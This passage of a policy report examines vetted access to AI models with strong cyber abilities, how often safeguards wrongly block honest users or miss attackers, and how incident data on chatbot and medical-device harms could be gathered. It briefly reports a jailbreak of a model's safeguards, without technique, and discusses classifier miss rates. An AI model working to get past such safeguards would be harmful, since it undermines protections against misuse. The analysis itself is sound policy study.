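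By December their positions had partly reversed. An individual with a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI offered reduced safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only to organisations with Daybreak Red, a tier individuals could not apply for. Identity checks may be objective, but a company can't use them to predict whether a correctly identified person will attack somebody. As models become more capable, OpenAI seems to want an organisation that can supervise the user.

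### Wrong blocks and missed attacks

A safeguard can err by blocking an honest user or by letting an attacker through. Anthropic has published figures on the first error, but mostly as changes between versions. It said Claude Code users could expect Fable 5.1's security safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less per session than Fable 5's did. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, security blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the two security figures measured the same thing, the total fall would be about 84%.

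Some of that improvement came from changing the rules. Starting with version 5.1, Anthropic let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, so the safeguards no longer needed to block requests that they had been right to block before. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, but fewer blocks alone don't prove it, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

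Readers also can't tell from the percentages how many of the remaining blocks are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable receives a million security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 99 attackers' requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Cutting wrong blocks by 60% would still leave about 4,000. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest requests, which is the best argument for giving professionals a separate route.

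There is less data on missed attacks. Before releasing version 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test its security safeguards and Gray Swan to run automated tests. It found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a bypass of the safeguards with the most serious consequences, and said the same of Fable 5. Yet *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. The government evidently took the failure seriously even though Anthropic did not rate it as critical.

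The models returned at the start of July with a classifier that blocked the known technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result, but it does not measure how well the safeguards handle unreported techniques. At 99%, one attempt in 100 would still succeed, so it also matters whether the company notices the 99 that fail. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It also requires data retention in its security programme, with exceptions for some organisations.

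### Honest users who are turned away

Vetting takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Refused applicants can reapply after a week and use the public models in the meantime. Because Fable can already find vulnerabilities, a refused defender loses less than the programmes' names suggest.

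Small testing firms have a harder time getting access than large companies. A firm qualifies for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work. A new firm with two excellent testers might therefore have to wait a year, while a large company can submit its latest annual report.

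Automated identity checks can also reject people without explaining why. In the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Anthropic's verification instantly but repeatedly failing OpenAI's, and suspects a bug. This is one person's account, and the two companies may apply different criteria. But according to OpenAI's help page on verifying organisations, staff cannot override a result or give more details about a decision, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

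Some organisations are refused for reasons they cannot change. The factors Anthropic listed in October included an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert its access or force it to share. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible concerns about misuse, but they could exclude a hospital's security team because of its country's government. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad.

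Good credentials do not guarantee access either. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK AI Security Institute was left out of testing before the model's release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Few organisations could have a better claim to expertise. A company that alone decides who is trustworthy can also end up deciding who examines its product.

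Cost is also a barrier for poorer countries and charities. Anthropic's programme excludes its free plan and requires secure logins, which take staff time to set up. Both companies offer some help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites non-profits, operators of critical infrastructure and volunteer maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

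Biologists had to wait longer than security workers. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it said that biology and chemistry researchers would have to use its Opus models for now, because Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic had just begun to enrol people in a separate programme with the US government. Delaying drug research by some months does real harm, though the patients who might have benefited will never know about it.

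### Shared accounts and indirect access

A photo ID shows who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. A doctor can leave a clinical tool open for a relative, and a thief can steal a security tester's password. Anthropic therefore sets conditions on use as well as on who gets access. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25, and both require company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or share Daybreak, and its biology programme requires them to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

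The rules are looser at the lowest tier. If a company on Anthropic's Team plan gets Defense Access, every user on its plan gets it, including people in accounts or sales. This is a reasonable compromise for low-risk work, but it means Anthropic has vetted the employer and not each employee.

A company can also let people benefit from a strong model without giving them direct access to it. Under one of Anthropic's arrangements, an approved security firm's staff use Mythos on a client's systems and review the results before handing them over. The client never types a request or sees the raw output. This is the closest of these arrangements to a prescription, because a professional decides how to use the tool for a particular client.

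Another option is to limit the model to certain tasks. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks their fixes. These customers get help with defensive work but not a general tool for attacking other people's systems. This helps organisations that lack security experts, which are the least likely to pass a credentials check.

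### How long a restriction can last

Vetting works only while the company controls access to the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer cannot check who uses these copies, watch for misuse or withdraw them. The best open-weight models have trailed the best restricted ones by months, so restricting a model mostly delays attackers' access to that level of ability.

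Anthropic's own releases suggest the delay could be short. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted in September, rediscovered 78.3% of the flaws in the company's security test. By October Anthropic had Opus 5.5, which scored 81.3% without safeguards. Other developers may take longer to catch up, but an ability that justifies special vetting in the autumn may be fairly ordinary by the following summer.

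A delay still helps if defenders use it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 when his team scanned the Firefox browser, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Attackers who later get a comparable model can't use the flaws Mozilla has already fixed against people who install the update. A head start helps less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

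Restricting access may not delay honest mistakes at all. A patient turned away from a clinician-only service can ask a general chatbot the same question a minute later. The restriction protects that patient only if the clinical tool would have been riskier for them to use than the chatbot. It might well have been riskier if it assumes knowledge that patients lack, but it might also have been more accurate.

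## What failure data would reveal harm among public users?

Companies can test products and vet users, but they learn only after release which harms they failed to prevent. Data on those harms would matter even more if the FDA accepted less evidence before release in exchange for closer monitoring. US medical device makers have had to report failures for decades, and the results show how hard it is to get useful information from people's homes.

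### Who has to report a device failure

Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that its device may have contributed to it. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals, nursing homes and other "user facilities" have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

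A private home is not a user facility, so patients and caregivers there have no duty to report device problems. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* encourages them to report problems anyway, including use errors. They can also complain to the manufacturer, even by phone, and the manufacturer must then decide whether the complaint is reportable. The FDA usually learns of a problem at home only if the user notices it, suspects the device and tells somebody. For example, a person who overlooks a faint line on a home HIV test may not realize that anything went wrong, and so may never report it.

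Health professionals also often fail to report harm involving medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% had come across such harm, but only about 17% had ever reported any. These averages are rough because results varied widely between the surveys it combined. Lay users probably report an even smaller share, because they have less training in recognising a device problem and no employer with a procedure for reporting it.

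### What the public database contains

The FDA publishes device reports in its MAUDE database. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report can include a description of the event, the device's model number, the outcome, who was operating the device, where it happened and whether the first person to report it was a health professional. In principle, researchers could use these fields to compare professional and lay use. But submitters can leave fields empty, and none records how many times people used the device without trouble.

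The categories are often uninformative as well. For late April to late August 2026, the FDA (2026) counted 72,988 reports with the code for harm "without identified device or use problem", and only 6,989 with the code "use of device problem". Some use errors are probably recorded in other categories. Another 156,996 reports concerned incorrect or imprecise readings, which can come from a faulty meter or from a user who stored the strips badly.

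MAUDE had 275 reports about a home glucose monitor made by DarioHealth. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that 231 of them were labeled "malfunction", although many attributed the problem to the user. In one case, the user had tested with expired strips. Anyone who counted only the labels would have concluded that the device kept breaking. The descriptions also call for caution, because a manufacturer has a reason to blame user error rather than a defect.

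Some medical device reports cover many events at once. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summary reports in *The BMJ*. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended summary reporting, but it continued to allow it through unpublished exemptions. In 38% of the summary reports, the manufacturer chose "insufficient information" to describe the device problem. Manufacturers wrongly listed another 11% as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

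Some home devices generate many reports. Chen (2026) analysed 14.4 million reports from 2020 to 2025 and found that continuous glucose monitors and insulin pumps accounted for more than half. Chen attributes this mainly to a few manufacturers that file very many reports. A device can therefore dominate the database because its maker reports diligently, even if a device that hardly appears is more dangerous.

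The FDA is replacing its separate adverse event databases with one system, which it said would include device reports by the end of May 2026. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE, the older device database, in mid-July. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system should make device reports easier to search and compare, but companies' reporting duties stay the same. The new system will still lack any information that nobody reported.

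### An error code with two meanings

People with diabetes use Trividia Health's TRUE METRIX meters to measure their blood glucose at home. The error code E-5 can mean that the test strip has failed or that the user's blood glucose is dangerously high. A user who assumes the strip is at fault may delay getting help, which MedTech Dive reports can lead to dehydration, an altered mental state or death.

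In February 2026 Trividia told customers that it was correcting the instructions. Trividia Health acknowledged in its announcement that the booklet did not emphasise that users with this code and symptoms of high glucose must seek medical attention immediately. By then, MedTech Dive reports, users had linked the code to 114 serious injuries and one death. The meters had been on sale since August 2014, so the injuries averaged about ten a year. At that rate, a pattern might have been hard to see in any one month, especially if some reports looked like ordinary strip failures.

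The correction added a warning and told users to retest with a new strip. In April the FDA went further and recommended that users move to other testing methods (*Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health*, 2026). The meters remained on sale. On 1 May Trividia Health (2026) said it was putting the new message in boxes of both meters and strips and was still developing a long-term correction.

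Putting the message in strip boxes makes sense, because somebody who bought the meter five years ago still buys strips. But a written warning is the weakest kind of control. Separate codes for a failed strip and very high glucose would be better, if the meter can tell them apart.

The FDA's *Blood Glucose Monitor Recall* (2026) also covers the professional version of the meter. A nurse who saw the E-5 code had the same inadequate instructions but could examine the patient and arrange a laboratory test. To find out how much these options helped, the FDA would need to know how often the code appeared in clinics and in homes, and what people did next.

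### The same count, very different risks

Suppose professionals use a product 10,000 times and the public uses it 10 million times, and each group produces 200 reports of harm. The table uses invented reporting rates to estimate how many people the product actually harmed.

| Invented figures | Professional release | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Reports of harm | 200 | 200 |
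| Reports as a share of uses | 2% | 0.002% |
| Share of harms that people report | 50% | 1% |
| Estimated harms | 400 | 20,000 |
| Estimated harms as a share of uses | 4% | 0.2% |

Professional use looks 1,000 times as dangerous as public use when only reported harms are counted. After the correction for unreported harms, it is 20 times as dangerous, but the public release has harmed 50 times as many people as professional use has. If the public reported one harm in 2,000, the two harm rates would be equal. Even a correct comparison could mislead, because professionals may use the product on sicker patients.

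Changes in the number of reports over time are equally hard to interpret. If a news story persuades users to report 2% of harms instead of 1%, the number of reports doubles even though the product is no more dangerous. The FDA warns against using MAUDE, its database of medical device reports, to estimate rates of harm, track them over time or compare devices, because it does not know how many events go unreported or how often people use each device.

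Researchers can sometimes compare two sources to estimate what share of harms is reported. Suppose hospitals ask every poisoning patient about AI advice and find 400 cases linked to one chatbot in a year. The chatbot's maker knows of 500 cases, including 20 of the hospitals' 400, or 5%. If it knows of the same share of all cases, the total is 500 ÷ 0.05 = 10,000. This estimate assumes the two sources are independent. If severe cases are more likely to reach both, the true total is higher.

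### News, incident laws and lawsuits

The FDA's device reporting rules do not currently cover general-purpose chatbots, so evidence of harm comes from scattered sources. One is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures drawn mainly from news coverage. Collections like this can reveal kinds of failure the maker never considered, such as a man replacing his table salt with bromide. They are much less likely to reveal that 10,000 people each took slightly too much of a medicine, because no single case would make the news.

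The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include an AI failure that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, so a single poisoning could qualify. But the company first has to learn of the poisoning and connect it to its model. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems has not yet taken effect.

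California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, has a much narrower purpose. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction. Developers would not have to report harm from bad diet advice under this law, even if many people followed the advice.

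Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This number could rise because more users are in distress, or because the chatbot has gained users or become better at recognising distress. Without the number of users and some measure of missed cases, the state will not be able to tell which.

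Lawsuits sometimes provide a long record of conversations together with the outcome, which the other sources lack. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation is correct, the company had data that could have shown the danger before anyone reported harm.

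A case like this reaches court only if somebody finds the chat history, suspects the chatbot and can get a lawyer. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often harm occurs, just as counts of fabricated citations do not give an error rate for lawyers or laypeople.

### Conversations that show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

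Unlike most incident data, these figures have a denominator. But they measure distress among users, not harm from the chatbot. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of it. To measure harm, OpenAI would need to know how the chatbot replied to these people and what happened to them afterwards.

The estimates also depend heavily on the program that detects these signs. Suppose 0.15% of users show them, and the program catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.235% of users, more than 1.5 times the true figure. A small change to the program could therefore be mistaken for a change in users' mental health.

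OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower than 9%, so that figure can't be used to calculate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply each week. A random sample of real crisis conversations would give a better estimate, but would require someone to read them.

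### Testing chatbots on voting rules

Outside researchers can find errors without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search tools. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers collected 151,872 answers using the exact wording of popular Google searches.

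In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure is more useful for judging harm, because many factual errors would not affect whether anyone could vote.

Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The 13.9% average may not represent what a typical voter saw, because these rates differ so much and some of the products have many more users than others. The products also gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Combining the two languages in failure data would hide much of the problem for Spanish speakers.

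NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets other companies' software send questions to Claude. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had obtained comparable results on Claude's public website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

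The same dispute arose in 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that voters in California could vote by text message. Meta objected that Llama 2 was for developers and was not what the public would use. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the testers acknowledged that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as public chatbots, but argued that chatbots and other services rely on those interfaces.

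Researchers can practically collect many thousands of answers through a developer interface, which other companies also use to build public products. But a chatbot's own website may add web searches, hidden instructions and safeguards that change the answer. States United's *AI and Elections* avoided this problem by testing public products, including a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI with and without a history of election-sceptic browsing. It found that they did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website.

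Researchers could settle most such disputes by sending a sample of questions through both the developer interface and the website. If the true error rates were 33% on the developer interface and 20% on the website, about 180 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should publish both results, because a safeguard that works only on the website does not protect people who use the model through another company's app.

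Even a perfect test of the answers would not show how many people missed a vote, because some voters will have checked the date elsewhere or asked a neighbour, and others may not have intended to vote.

### What the maker can see

A chatbot's maker often has the user's exact words and the reply, even for conversations nobody complained about, whereas the maker of an ordinary glucose meter does not see users misunderstand an error code or use expired strips. After learning of the bromide case, a company that kept its conversations could search for other people who asked what can replace salt, see which were told about bromide, and count how often the question came up.

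A conversation with an AI usually ends before the outcome is known. If somebody asks about chest pain and then stops typing, they may have called an ambulance, fallen asleep or died. The physicians who treated a man with bromism knew the outcome but never obtained his conversation with ChatGPT. Linking conversations to outcomes would help. For example, a patient could give a doctor the conversation's reference number, and the doctor could then report the outcome to the AI's maker.

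The maker could also ask a random sample of users what they did after a risky conversation. The answers would be more useful than complaints, because they would also come from people who came to no harm. But people in hospital are among the least likely to reply.

Privacy limits how much of this data a chatbot's maker can collect and read. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they may hide from their families, and some would stop asking for help if they thought an employee might read their messages. Some business customers also have agreements that prevent the maker from keeping their data.

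Deleting conversations protects users' privacy, but it also removes evidence of slow harms. The man in the case report took bromide for three months. If a company deleted every conversation after 30 days, his first exchange about salt would have been gone about two months before he reached hospital. As a compromise, the company could use software to classify conversations before deleting them and keep only counts, such as how many people asked about replacing salt and how many replies mentioned bromide. This would preserve the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, but not the details of a failure that nobody knew to look for.

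### A minimum record for each incident

Incident reports would be much easier to compare if they all contained the same seven facts. The table applies them to the bromide case.

| Fact | What to record | The bromide case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of user | Whether the person had training in this task, and whether they asked for themselves | A layperson asking about his own diet |
| Task | What the person was trying to do | Replace table salt in food |
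| Error | What went wrong in the question, the answer or the user's interpretation | Probably an answer that listed bromide without a health warning |
| Whether anyone noticed | Who noticed, how, and whether this was before the harm | Nobody for three months, then hospital physicians |
| Outcome | What happened to the person, with "no harm" and "unknown" as options | Bromism and three weeks in hospital, then recovery |
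| Model version | The model, the date, the app or interface, and the active safeguards | Uncertain, because the physicians never saw the conversation |
| Number of comparable uses | How often similar users attempted the same task with that version | Unknown outside OpenAI |

None of these facts requires a name or a full transcript. The maker can supply the version and the number of uses, while the user or a doctor is usually the best source for the outcome. Users should be classified by their training in the task, not by whether they hold a licence.

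Recording who noticed an error lets researchers learn from near misses. If a pharmacist stops a wrong dose suggested by the tool, nobody is hurt, but the same mistake could injure somebody at home. With enough reports of both caught and uncaught errors, researchers could begin to estimate what share of a tool's errors professionals and the public each catch. They would have to account for underreporting, because people seldom report errors they correct immediately.

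Failure data should include the model version because a company may update its chatbot several times a year. Suppose users filed 40 reports in two million uses of an old version and 40 in 500,000 uses of a new one. The new version's rate is four times as high, but an annual total of 80 reports would not show the increase.

"Comparable uses" is the hardest of the seven to define, and a company could choose a definition that makes its product look safe. Ten poisonings among a billion conversations about health is a rate of one in 100 million. If only 5,000 of those conversations were about replacing salt, the rate among them is one in 500. The company would need the second rate to see that it should change how its chatbot answers questions about salt.
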